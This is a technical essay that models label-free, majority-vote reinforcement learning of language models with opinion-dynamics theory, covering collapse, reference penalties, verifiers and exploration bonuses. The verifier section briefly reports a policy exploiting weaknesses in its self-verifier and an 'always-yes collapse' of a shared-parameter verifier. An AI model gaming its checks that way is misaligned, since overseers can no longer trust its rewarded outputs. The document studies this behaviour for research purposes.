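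If all the agents are identical, the odds among an agent's neighbours equal its own, so each round raises the odds to the power b + 1, which multiplies the logit by b + 1. With b = 1, support that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds. Each round of this sharpening has the same effect as dividing a language model's sampling temperature over the two answers by b + 1.

Majority-vote training agrees with this rule near a tie. With groups of three and plain REINFORCE, each update multiplies a small logit by about 1 + η/8, which corresponds to b = 0.0125 at a step size of 0.1. The equivalent b falls to about a ninth of that value by the time the leading answer reaches 95%, whereas the bias in Dandekar and colleagues' model stays constant. Like majority rule, their model therefore predicts the right winner but greatly overstates how fast the losing answer disappears.

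With more than two answers, biased assimilation also wrongly predicts the order in which answers decline. Squaring probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 and rescaling them gives 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03, so the runner-up's advantage over the third answer grows from 3:1 to 9:1. A vote in a large group lowers the runner-up's logit most, so that ratio shrinks. On a question where the runner-up is correct, biased assimilation would make the correct answer look safer than it is.

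### When biased agents polarize

The main theorem concerns two equal groups, or islands, in which every agent has h times as many links inside its island as outside. Agents give no weight to their own opinions. One island starts with support x₀ above one half and the other with 1 − x₀.

| Bias | Outcome |
|---|---|
| b at least 1 | Polarization: one island ends at 1, the other at 0 |
| b between 2/(h + 1) and 1 | Lasting disagreement at intermediate values |
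| b below 2/(h + 1) | Consensus at one half |

The lower threshold comes from how opinions change near one half. An agent's own bias multiplies its logit by b, and its neighbours add (h − 1)/(h + 1) times that logit, less than the full amount because some of them belong to the other island. The gap between islands grows if the two factors sum to more than 1, which means b > 2/(h + 1). With three times as many links inside an island as outside it, the threshold is 0.5. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that plain averaging never increases their measure of disagreement on any network with symmetric weights, so segregation alone can't polarize the agents.

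The theorem has a serious weakness as a model of many questions, because it assumes the islands start as exact mirror images. With b = 1 and h = 3, islands that start at 60% and 40% polarize, as the theorem implies. But if they start at 63% and 43%, both reach full support under the same rule.

The reason is similar to the one in Ding's collective model, where a common shift grows while a question is undecided and shrinks once answers are confident. When both islands are near one half, a shift they share almost doubles each round, while the gap between them grows by only half. The shift stops growing as the islands become confident. From a 60:40 start, a very small shift grows nearly 30-fold before it stops, so polarization survives only a slight imbalance.

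### Learning from approval

Banisch and Olbrich's model has the most in common with a consensus reward, because its agents learn by reinforcement. Each agent keeps a value Q(o) for each of two opinions, +1 and −1. At every step, a random agent expresses an opinion to a random neighbour, who responds with an opinion of its own. The reward r is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, and the agent updates the value of the opinion it expressed:

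Q(o) ← (1 − α)Q(o) + αr.

The learning rate α is 0.05 in most of the simulations. Agents express the opinion with the higher value, but one time in ten they try the other.

As in majority-vote training, agents are rewarded for agreement whether or not they are right. They differ from language models in two ways. A language model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, while these agents nearly always express the opinion they value more, so a weak preference influences neighbours as much as a strong one. An agent's conviction, the difference between the values it gives the two opinions, settles at twice the average opinion of its neighbours and can't exceed 2, whereas a logit can grow without limit.

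Camps form because agents are rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours, not because agents who differ repel or ignore one another. In one simulation, 100 agents had random positions on a square and links to everyone within a short distance. Convictions first weakened, since agents met as much disagreement as approval. Neighbourhoods then aligned by chance. Agents inside them became steadily more convinced, while those on the borders remained less certain. When Banisch and Olbrich used networks of random links with no spatial structure, agents reached consensus whenever the network was connected.

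Camps are stable as long as every agent has at least half its links inside its own camp. Suppose agents A and B are linked, and A also has ten neighbours who favour −1, while B also has two who favour +1. If each keeps its group's opinion, A's average reward is 9/11 and B's is 1/3. Either agent's reward would change sign if it switched, so neither gains by switching. For two large communities of equal size, the division becomes unstable when links between them are as likely as links within them. In simulations with higher learning rates, it broke down somewhat before that point, because a run of chance meetings could convert a few agents and start a cascade.

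This condition explains why voting has such different effects within a question and between questions. Within a question, any sample can share a group with any other, so a minority answer has no separate community in which to persist. The reward does not link different questions, so each one is a closed community. If rewards were the only channel of influence, divided answers would always be stable, but questions also influence one another through shared parameters.

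Opinion dynamics applies most literally to several language models that reward one another, and it makes a testable prediction about them. Two sets of models could keep giving rival answers indefinitely if each model received most of its labels from its own set. The ring in *Co-RL* cannot sustain this division, because wherever the two sets meet, some model receives all its labels from the other set.

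### Paying for balanced answers

One way to counter a drift towards one answer is to reward variety across questions. Ding adds a bonus βH(p̄) to the objective for each batch, where p̄ is the average probability of one of the two answers over the batch, H is the entropy, and β is the weight. The bonus is largest when p̄ is one half, but the model can still become confident on individual questions, as long as it favours each answer equally often.

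To find the weight needed, suppose all logits shift by a small amount w. If each question's leading answer has probability p, the average p̄ moves by p(1 − p)w. The entropy bonus then pushes the logits back by 4β[p(1 − p)]²w on average, while the vote pushes them further by F′w, where F′ is the slope of the single-question drift. The bonus wins if

β > F′ / (4[p(1 − p)]²).

The right-hand side is largest at a tie, where it is (1/8)/(4/16) = 1/2. A weight above 1/2 should therefore prevent this collapse at any level of confidence. In simulations of the simplified model with up to 8,192 questions, no run collapsed at weights of 0.5 or more, and accuracy stayed at 78%, the same as with separate sharpening. At a weight of 0.25, runs with 8,192 questions collapsed but runs with 512 did not.

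Ding then tried the bonus on one of the small Transformers, which was right on 82% of held-out inputs before label-free training. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended with one answer for nearly everything. Two of eight did at a weight of 0.25, and none of the 24 runs at weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 did. The threshold still applied, but accuracy fell to about 50% at every weight. The networks trained with a large enough bonus gave balanced answers, with logits averaging about 7 in absolute value, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. Their answers matched no simple feature of the input more than 58% of the time.

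Ding's explanation is that the kernel has many directions in which one update moves large numbers of questions together. The strongest moves all of them towards the same answer, and its eigenvalue in the initial network was about 14,500. The next three, with eigenvalues of about 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300, move some questions one way and others the opposite way, in patterns unrelated to the network's current answers. All four eigenvalues are far above 94, the average effect of an update on its own question. The bonus blocks only the strongest direction because the others leave the overall balance unchanged. Undecided questions amplify these other directions in the same way as the strongest. The eigenvalues make this explanation plausible, and comparing the final answers with the pattern of the second direction would test it directly.

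### Why balance is not a sign of health

For a task with two answers, each correct half the time, confidence and balance leave the most important distinction invisible:

| State of the model | Confident on each question | Balanced across questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | yes | no | 50% |
| Correct answer to each question | yes | yes | 100% |
| Rule unrelated to the task | yes | yes | about 50% |

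There are 252 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions with five yeses and five noes, and only one is entirely correct. Choosing among them at random gets half the answers right on average, the same as answering "yes" to every question. If a model's answers are confident and balanced, they depend on the question, but they may depend on the wrong features of it. Ding warns that the bonus can also do harm when the true answers are uneven, because it pulls the model away from the correct proportions.

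Monitoring has the same gap in open-ended mathematics. Counting how often each answer appears would catch a model that answers 1 to every problem, but not one that always copies the last number in the problem. The second model's answers would vary between problems, while being unanimous within each problem and almost always wrong.

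## Stubborn agents: fixed reference models, labelled data and verifiers

The bonus for balanced answers failed in Ding's Transformers because it added no information about which answers were true. Opinion models can include a fixed outside influence through stubborn agents, who never change their opinion or are always pulled back toward their starting one. Possible counterparts in training are a penalty for departing from a reference policy, correct labels for some of the updates, a slowly changing teacher that supplies the labels, and a verifier that checks each answer. Whether one of these prevents lock-in depends mostly on how it enters the update.

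### Averaging with a pull back to the start

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept DeGroot's averaging but let agents hold on to part of their starting opinions. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, write one round as

x(k+1) = ΛW x(k) + (I − Λ)u.

Here u is the list of starting opinions, W is DeGroot's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of susceptibilities between 0 and 1. An agent with susceptibility 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and an agent with susceptibility 0 never moves. Setting x(k+1) equal to x(k) and solving gives the limit

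x* = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)u.

Parsegov and colleagues prove that opinions converge to this limit if every agent is either stubborn or influenced by a stubborn agent, directly or through other agents.

In the earlier example, A, B and C started at 34, 34 and 40 and converged to 35.5 by averaging. If each keeps 20% of the weight on its starting opinion, they settle at 34.8, 35.2 and 36.8 instead. The gap between A and C shrinks from 6 to 2 and stays there.

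Even a very weak anchor can determine where an averaging group ends up. If C alone keeps 1% of the weight on its starting opinion, all three agents end at 40 rather than 34, because only C keeps reintroducing its starting opinion. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018) shows that, under suitable assumptions, a group with very weak anchors comes close to consensus, but generally not at the value that DeGroot's model predicts.

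However, the anchors have to last. In *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024) let the agents' stubbornness fade over time. If it fades to zero equally for all agents, they reach the same consensus as they would without stubbornness, but later.

### Zealots in the voter model

A zealot in the voter model is a voter whom others can copy but who never copies anyone. A finite group eventually adopts the zealots' opinion if they all share one, but it can never become unanimous if they disagree. *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (2021) attributes the idea to the physicist Mauro Mobilia, and the analysis of groups with several zealots to Mobilia and colleagues and to Yildiz and colleagues.

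Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, worked out the case where every voter can copy every other. With Z₊ zealots for one opinion and Z₋ for the other, the first opinion's long-run average share is Z₊/(Z₊ + Z₋), whatever its initial share. With Z zealots on each side, the share fluctuates around one half by an amount proportional to 1/√Z, regardless of population size. With one zealot on each side, every split is about equally likely. With 32 on each side, the share typically stays within about six percentage points of one half.

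In *Opinion fluctuations and persistent disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues found similar behaviour when agents hold numerical opinions and meet at random. Stubborn agents who disagree with each other prevent consensus, and everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating.

The closest counterpart to stubborn agents in training is a small set of fixed solutions that the trainer mixes into every batch. If several routes lead to the correct answer and all earn the same reward, copying at random would eventually eliminate all but one. A few fixed solutions for each route would keep them all in use. A few are enough only because random copying, unlike a majority vote, doesn't favour the leading route. Resisting a majority vote takes a much larger group of stubborn agents.

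### The 17% threshold

*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) added stubborn agents to the majority-rule model for groups of three. Let p be the total share of agents who hold the answer 36, including a fixed share a who never give it up. The calculation changes only for groups with one supporter of 36 and two opponents, because an inflexible supporter keeps the answer instead of switching to the majority's, as an ordinary supporter would.

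Such a group has an inflexible supporter with probability 3a(1 − p)², and one of its three members then keeps the answer 36. This adds a(1 − p)² to the new share:

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)².

Subtracting p and factoring gives the change in one round:

p′ − p = (1 − p)[2p² − (1 + a)p + a].

The bracket is zero at

p = [1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²)] / 4.

The larger value is the tipping point. If the share starts below it, the share settles at the smaller value, a minority that includes the inflexible agents. With a = 0.15, for example, 36 wins if its share starts above 37.5%, and its share settles at 20% if it starts below that.

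As a grows, the two values approach each other, and they meet when 1 − 6a + a² = 0, at a = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that share there is no tipping point, and the inflexible side wins from any start, though sometimes slowly. Galam and Jacobs calculate that when 20% of the population are inflexible supporters and everyone else starts opposed, the minority needs 15 rounds to become a majority and six more to win nearly everyone.

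Inflexible agents on the other side make this harder. If 15% of the population is inflexibly wrong, the correct side needs about 20.5% to be sure of a majority. With equal shares b on both sides, the change in one round is

p′ − p = (2p − 1)[p(1 − p) − b].

When b is below 25%, the initial majority still wins, but a permanent minority remains. Above 25%, the population always returns to an even split.

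The 17% figure applies to random groups of three with no other influences. Dornelas, Anteneodo and colleagues (2025) note in *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* that earlier work on several models found a minimum number of zealots needed for consensus, and that the zealots' effect depends on the network and the rules of interaction.

### A fixed reference policy stops the process early

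The penalty for departing from a reference policy has the same form as a Friedkin–Johnsen anchor. For a question with two answers, let z be the policy's logit and z_ref the reference policy's. Under the natural gradient, one update is

z′ = (1 − ηβ)z + ηβ z_ref + η × (push from the vote).

The anchor's weight is ηβ, the step size times the penalty coefficient. The rest of the update differs from Friedkin and Johnsen's model because the vote pushes the logit away from zero instead of averaging it with others. The ordinary gradient multiplies both the penalty and the vote's push by p(1 − p), which changes how fast the logit moves but not the point where they balance.

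In a very large group, the leading answer wins every vote, so the push is 1 and the logit stops at z_ref + 1/β. If the leading answer starts at 60% and β = 1, its odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5e and its probability rises to about 80%.

The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues predicts certainty instead, because its proof replaces the reference with the updated policy after every step. The table compares the two cases for β = 1, assuming each update reaches the optimum. The last column keeps the reference fixed but divides the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

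| Update | Reference reset every step | Fixed reference | Fixed reference, GRPO rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% | 99.97% |

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) prove the fixed-reference result in an appendix to *SIMIT*, a paper on self-improving vision-language models. With a constant coefficient and rewards of 0 and 1, every update after the first returns the same distribution, so more training on the question doesn't make the policy more certain.

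The anchor doesn't help a correct minority, though. If the leading answer m is wrong, the correct answer's probability falls from p₀ to

p₀ / [1 + p₀(m)(e^{1/β} − 1)],

where p₀(m) is the leading answer's initial probability. In the example, a correct answer that starts at 40% drops to 20% and stays there. Kaya and colleagues also prove that the initial majority never changes if the groups are very large. With finite groups, it could change by chance, but that is unlikely once the lead is substantial. If the leading answer starts at 75% and each group has 32 responses, it keeps its lead through ten rounds with a probability of at least 98%.

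GRPO weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model as the policy becomes more certain. Kaya and colleagues show that dividing by the rewards' standard deviation s is equivalent to reducing the penalty's coefficient from β to βs. They use this to extend their result about the majority to GRPO, but their result that updates stop after the first does not extend to it. As a group approaches unanimity, s approaches zero and so does the effective penalty, so with very large groups the policy converges on one answer even if the reference is fixed. Small groups limit this effect because many of them are unanimous, and in a unanimous group only the penalty changes the policy. With groups of eight, small steps and β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% probability levels off at about 95%.

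All these results concern training on one question at a time. Kaya and colleagues point out that shared parameters can make a model behave in ways the results don't cover.

### How strong the penalty has to be

The push from the vote is weaker in small groups, where chance often decides the majority. With groups of three and plain REINFORCE, the drift from the vote is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and the penalty pulls back at β p(1 − p)(z − z_ref). They balance when

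2p − 1 = β(z − z_ref).

Suppose the reference is neutral, so z_ref = 0, and let m = 2p − 1 be the margin between the two answers. Since m = tanh(z/2), the balance condition becomes

m = tanh(m / (2β)).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. Near m = 0, the right-hand side has slope 1/(2β). If β is above 1/2, the slope is below 1 and the even split is the only solution, so any lead fades. If β is below 1/2, two more solutions appear, one with each answer ahead, and the even split becomes unstable.

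The same equation gives the magnetization of a Curie–Weiss magnet, with 2β in place of the temperature. Starnini and colleagues describe a similar transition in voter models that respond nonlinearly to the majority. The distribution of opinions has two peaks when there are few zealots, and one peak when the number of zealots exceeds a critical value.

Just below the threshold, the winning answer is only slightly ahead, but it soon takes nearly everything:

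| Penalty coefficient β | Leading answer ends at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% |
| 0.4 | 85.5% |
| 0.3 | 95.4% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

Actual training runs have used much smaller coefficients, between 0.001 and 0.04. Even at 0.04, the losing answer would end with a probability of about one in 70 billion. The policy would never become completely certain, but no practical number of samples could distinguish it from one that had. The threshold is higher in other settings. For GRPO it is 0.71 with groups of three, rising to about 1.85 with groups of eight because small leads show up more reliably in larger groups.

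This kind of anchor is much weaker than the inflexible agents in Galam and Jacobs's model. If 4% of the population is inflexible on each side, the losing opinion keeps a little over 4%. A penalty coefficient of 0.04 gives the losing opinion almost no protection, because the penalty grows only in proportion to the logit, and the logit can become very large before the penalty offsets the effect of the vote.

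The penalty could also prevent collapse across questions. In Ding's model, a small shift shared by all questions grows because undecided questions amplify it. At the start of training, the penalty opposes a shift w with an average force of β p(1 − p)w, while the vote amplifies it by F′w, where F′ is the slope of the single-question drift. With groups of three, the penalty is initially stronger than the vote's amplification if β exceeds F′/[p(1 − p)]. This threshold is 0.41 when each leading answer has a probability of 62%, and at most 0.5 at any level of confidence.

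He and colleagues found that tuning the penalty, along with other settings, rarely did more than delay the collapse. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the coefficient they tried, 0.005, is a hundredth of the threshold for groups of three. Runs with coefficients between 0.1 and 2 would be more informative. Such strong penalties need not stop learning altogether. With groups of three and a coefficient of 0.5, an answer that the reference policy gives 60% of the time would still rise to 87%.

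If a trainer gradually reduces the penalty to zero, the anchor should delay consensus without preventing it, as Ballotta and colleagues found for averaging. Regularly replacing the reference with the current policy has much the same effect, because the anchor then moves with the answers it was supposed to hold back.

### Correct labels for some of the updates

An answer key looks like a natural counterpart to an inflexible minority that is right. Suppose a share a of the updates on one question uses the correct answer for the reward and the rest use a majority vote. With groups of three and plain REINFORCE, the answer key produces a drift of p(1 − p), so the total is

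p(1 − p)[(1 − a)(2p − 1) + a].

The tipping point is at p = (1 − 2a)/[2(1 − a)], and it disappears only when a reaches 50%, not 17%.

An inflexible agent holds the correct answer in every round, however unpopular it is, but an answer key can reward a correct response only when the model samples one. As correct responses become rarer, the model receives this reward less often.

Training on a written correct solution avoids this problem, because the trainer supplies the response. Each such update raises the logit by 1 − p, which is largest when the correct answer is rarest. If a share a of the updates works this way, the drift is

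(1 − p)[(1 − a)p(2p − 1) + a],

and the tipping point disappears at a = 1/9, or about 11%. The table gives the starting probability that the correct answer needs to win in each case.

| Share a | Inflexible agents | Answer-key rewards | Written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| 15% | 37.5% | 41% | any |
| 20% | any | 37.5% | any |
| 50% | any | any | any |

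There is little reason to hold a vote on a question whose correct answer is available. The more useful case is a training set with labels for some questions and votes on the others, where the labelled questions have to influence the unlabelled ones through shared parameters. The labelled questions then resemble stubborn agents in a network, although training on the unlabelled questions can still change the model's answers to them.

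Ding's model gives a rough idea of how many labels this would take. With the worked case's coefficients of +0.096 for votes and −0.035 for an answer key, nearly three-quarters of the training questions would need labels to stop a harmful shared shift from growing. Labelling 10% of them would slow its initial growth by only about 14%.

That may be too pessimistic. The calculation follows a single parameter that favours one answer on every question. Labels could also strengthen skills that many questions need. A slower shift might also be enough, because the shift stops growing once most questions have confident answers.

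Rahman and colleagues came closest to measuring a critical share in their experiment with corrupted labels, but they measured the share of wrong labels and used no voting. The share that did damage also differed between Qwen and Llama models, so the results don't support 17% as a general threshold. A direct test would vary the labelled share from zero to one half, use votes for the remaining questions, and check whether the rate of collapse falls suddenly or gradually.

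A model can also create labelled examples for itself. In *SIMIT*, a vision-language model writes a new question and its answer, then produces an image that makes the answer correct. Since the label exists before the model tries to solve the problem, a majority can't change it. Kaya and colleagues compared training on these examples with TTRL, using BAGEL-7B on 17 benchmarks. The average relative gain was 6.39% for SIMIT and 0.59% for TTRL.

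Most of the difference came from image captions and questions about images. Different captions of the same image rarely match word for word, so a vote on them has little meaning. On documents and charts, where answers are easier to compare, TTRL gained 1.5% and SIMIT 1.3%. The experiment therefore supports constructed labels mainly where voting works poorly. These labels also aren't fully independent of the model, because the same model checks whether each image fits its answer.

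### Slow teachers and rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making a model's labels depend less on its current answers, both separately and together.

The version called Co-rewarding-II uses a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. At every update, the teacher answers the question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the student, the model in training. The teacher then moves a small distance towards the student:

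teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student.

The weight α rises during training, so the teacher changes relatively quickly at first and hardly at all near the end. In terms of opinion dynamics, the teacher is a stubborn agent that becomes more stubborn over time.

On a single question, this doesn't change which answer the student is likely to settle on. The teacher starts as a copy of the student, so it has the same majority answer. It rewards the student for giving that answer, then moves further towards it as the student does.

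The teacher can do more to prevent collapse across questions. For simplicity, suppose each label is one answer sampled from the teacher. If the student gives an answer with probability p and the teacher gives it with probability q, the student's drift is

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

When p and q are equal, this equals the majority-vote drift for groups of three. In the worked case of Ding's model, a shared shift in the teacher's logits changes the drift by +0.110 per unit, and the same shift in the student's logits changes it by −0.014, so the positive feedback comes entirely from the labels. A frozen teacher would remove this feedback. A slowly updated teacher would delay it, which might give the model time to settle confidently on a separate answer to each question.

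Co-rewarding-I rewords each question without changing its mathematical content. The model answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. No part of this arrangement is stubborn. It resembles the exchange of labels in *Co-RL*, except that the labels pass between two versions of a question, both answered with the same parameters. The exchange can correct an error caused by the wording of one version. If both versions produce the same wrong majority answer, it reinforces the error, so a model that answers 1 to everything would still receive full reward.

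Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on several model families. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH problem set. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 31.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 58.6 |
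| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 60.3 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 59.9 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 60.3 |

On average, both methods beat the majority vote and match training with the answer key. The match depends on GSM8K, where training with the answer key did worse than the majority vote and all three versions of Co-rewarding. The answer key did best on the other three benchmarks. All three versions of Co-rewarding did slightly worse than the majority vote on AIME 2024, but a difference of one or two points on 30 problems means little.

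Zhang and colleagues also report that training with their methods stayed stable where other label-free methods collapsed. The slow teacher's stability fits the idea of a stubborn agent, but that idea doesn't explain why rephrasing, which has no fixed point, does about as well. Rephrasing more likely works by making the labels more accurate or the errors less alike. Training with a range of fixed values of α would show whether stability depends on how slowly the teacher changes.

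A slow teacher also has a drawback, because its labels reflect little of what the student has learned during training. In the gradient study by Wilson, Huang and Huang, labels from the original model gave a much weaker useful update than current votes did.

### Verifiers

A verifier checks whether an answer meets the problem's conditions, so the reward need not depend on how popular the answer is. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A single calculation is enough to check an expression, even though finding a correct one can take many attempts.

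He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In the self-verification runs, the model wrote solutions and then judged whether they were correct under a separate prompt. They compared these runs with runs rewarded by an answer checker and runs rewarded for low entropy over whole responses.

Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. About 200 updates into training, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting weaknesses in the verifier. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Models that already followed instructions well started from a higher level and were less sensitive to the wording of the verification prompt.

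A simple calculation shows why a verifier can succeed where a vote fails. Suppose it accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. With two answers and plain REINFORCE, the drift towards the correct answer is

p(1 − p)(t − f).

This has the same sign for every p, so there is no tipping point. As long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, even a small correct minority grows. It may grow very slowly at first, because the verifier, like an answer key, can reward only answers the model writes.

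Mixing the verifier's reward with a majority vote brings the tipping point back unless the verifier has enough weight. With groups of three, the verifier's share of the total reward must exceed 1/(1 + t − f) to prevent this, where t is the fraction of correct answers it accepts and f is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. The threshold is 50% for a perfect verifier and 59% for one that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

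The Countdown experiment is encouraging but narrow. Its baseline was an entropy reward, not a majority vote. The runs lasted only 500 to 600 updates, while the most stable runs that rewarded a model's own confidence or agreement collapsed after about 1,000. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, whereas judging a competition proof can be nearly as hard as writing one. A model that makes a mistake in a proof may well repeat it when checking.

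Self-verification is also less stubborn than it looks, because the verifier shares parameters with the policy and can undergo the "always-yes collapse" described in *Soft-SVeRL*. A separate program that evaluates the expression doesn't have this weakness, and it applies the same criteria throughout training.

But a fixed standard can be wrong. The condition that t exceeds f compares averages, while training selects individual answers. Suppose a verifier accepts the correct answer 90% of the time and rejects almost every wrong one, but always accepts one particular mistake. Its average error rate on wrong answers may be tiny, but the reward still favours that mistake over the correct answer. Since the verifier never changes, further training makes the mistake more common.

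## Exploration bonuses as random changes of opinion

Agents in an opinion model can prevent consensus without favouring any answer if they sometimes choose at random or oppose the majority, whereas a stubborn agent or a verifier favours a particular answer. Exploration, meaning any term in the reward or the loss that spreads probability over many answers regardless of which they are, has the same effect in training. In both settings, consensus becomes impossible above some level of noise. That level is close to zero when agents copy one another, but substantial when they follow a majority.

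### Noise among copiers and among conformists

In the noisy voter model, a voter usually copies a randomly chosen voter but occasionally picks an opinion at random. Starnini and colleagues simulated 500 such voters. When the rate of random changes was 1/2000, the population spent most of its time near consensus. When it was 1/50, about half the voters held each opinion.

According to *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016), if everyone can copy everyone, the change between these two patterns comes at a noise rate of h/N, where h is the rate of copying and N is the number of voters. Almost any noise therefore prevents consensus in a large population, because random copiers reach agreement only by chance, and chance has a weak effect in large groups. A few contrarians, who adopt the opposite of the opinion they encounter, are just as effective at preventing consensus. In *The noisy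 voter model under the influence of contrarians*, Khalil and Toral (2018) found that the near-consensus phase disappears once the population includes four contrarians.

A pull towards the majority changes how much noise is needed to prevent consensus. *Polarization-induced stress in the noisy voter model* (2024) describes a version in which the chance of adopting an opinion depends on its share raised to a power α. When α is between 1 and 5, whether the population stays near consensus depends on the amount of noise. With α = 2, the expected change from copying is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the same as the majority-rule drift for groups of three, and the noise needed to prevent consensus no longer shrinks as the population grows.

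Galam, in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, added contrarians to majority rule. After each round in groups of three, a share q of the population switches to the other side. One round gives

p′ = (1 − 2q)(3p² − 2p³) + q.

With 10% contrarians, an opinion that starts at 45% falls to 15% over 17 rounds and stays there. Without them, it disappears in eight rounds. The slope of the formula at an even split is (3/2)(1 − 2q), which drops below 1 when the share of contrarians, q, exceeds 1/6. Above that share, every population moves to an even split and stays there, although individuals keep changing their minds. Replacing each contrarian with two people who choose at random gives the same equation, so more than a third of the population must choose at random to have the same effect.

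Larger groups need more contrarians because they detect a small lead more reliably. By Galam's formula, the threshold is 23% for groups of five and 30% for groups of nine. (The paper prints 33% for groups of five, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The effect of contrarians also depends on when they act. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* gives them one probability of opposing a unanimous group and another of opposing a two-to-one majority. The even split becomes the only outcome when the two probabilities add up to more than 1/3, unless both are very high. If contrarians never oppose a unanimous group, complete consensus remains possible as long as they oppose fewer than a third of two-to-one majorities. A bonus for rare answers has the same limitation in training, since a unanimous group contains no rare answer to reward.

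### Selection and mutation

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Jaeho Hwang and Uiwon Hwang studied how much exploration a language model needs. Their simplest case uses an agreement reward, which pays each response the share of the other samples that give the same answer. In a large group, this is just the answer's probability. They add a pull of strength c towards the uniform policy, which gives all n possible answers equal probability. Under the natural gradient, the probability of answer i then changes at the rate

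pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ), with S = Σ pⱼ².

This is a case of the selection-mutation equation from population genetics, which Hwang and Hwang trace to a 1985 paper by Hofbauer. The first term, selection, increases the share of any answer more common than the average S. The second term, mutation, keeps turning a fraction of the population into randomly chosen types.

With two answers, the selection term is again the majority-rule drift, and the whole expression becomes (2p − 1)[p(1 − p) − c/2]. The model with equal numbers of inflexible agents on each side has the same equation, with their share b in place of c/2, so an observer who saw only the shares could not tell whether some agents were choosing at random or some were inflexible.

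More answers bring a new effect. Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. M then changes at the rate

(M − 1/n) · [n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M) − c].

The leader gains when the bracket is positive. For a tiny lead, M and the first part of the bracket are both close to 1/n, so the lead grows if c is below 1/n. The first part is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), so every lead shrinks if c is above this value. Hwang and Hwang prove that the two boundaries also hold when the trailing answers are unequal, and under the ordinary gradient as well as the natural one. They call a policy committed when one answer leads.

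- Below 1/n, only committed policies are stable, and almost every start ends with its initial leader in front.
- Above n/(4(n − 1)), only the uniform policy is stable.
- Between the two, both kinds are stable, and the start decides.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.278. The table shows where the leading answer ends up from three starts.

| Strength c | Leader starts at 15% | Leader starts at 30% | Leader starts at 99% |
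|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A pull of 0.25 keeps an undecided model undecided but can't break up a majority that has already formed. That takes a pull of more than 0.278, after which the trainer can lower c to just above 0.10 without the majority returning. Preventing collapse therefore requires the least pull at the start of training. It takes 0.142 from a 15% lead and 0.233 from a 30% lead, and once the leader holds half the probability, it takes as much as undoing a complete collapse. With only two answers, both boundaries equal 1/2 and the effect disappears, so the two-opinion models above don't show it.

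### The majority vote needs more exploration

The majority-vote reward favours a small lead more strongly than the agreement reward does. An answer with 15% of the probability earns only slightly more agreement than one with 10%, but it wins the vote much more often. Hwang and Hwang calculated the boundaries for ten answers by summing over every possible vote count. For the majority vote, they assumed one leading answer and equal probabilities for the rest.

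| Reward | Group size | Uniform policy stable above | Committed policy unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 16 | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Majority vote | 16 | 0.363 | 0.766 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 0.623 | 1.290 |

As with Galam's contrarians, larger groups raise the threshold.

In this model, a pull towards the uniform policy prevents commitment only by making all the answers equally likely. A trainer would usually prefer to keep a leading answer and some alternatives. A bonus for rare answers can do this, but the coefficient it needs depends on where the trainer adds the bonus.

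### Before or after normalization

Hwang and Hwang studied a bonus of −ln(N/G) for each response, where N is the number of responses in the group with the same answer and G is the group size. The trainer can add the bonus to the reward before GRPO normalizes it by the group's standard deviation, or to the advantage afterwards.

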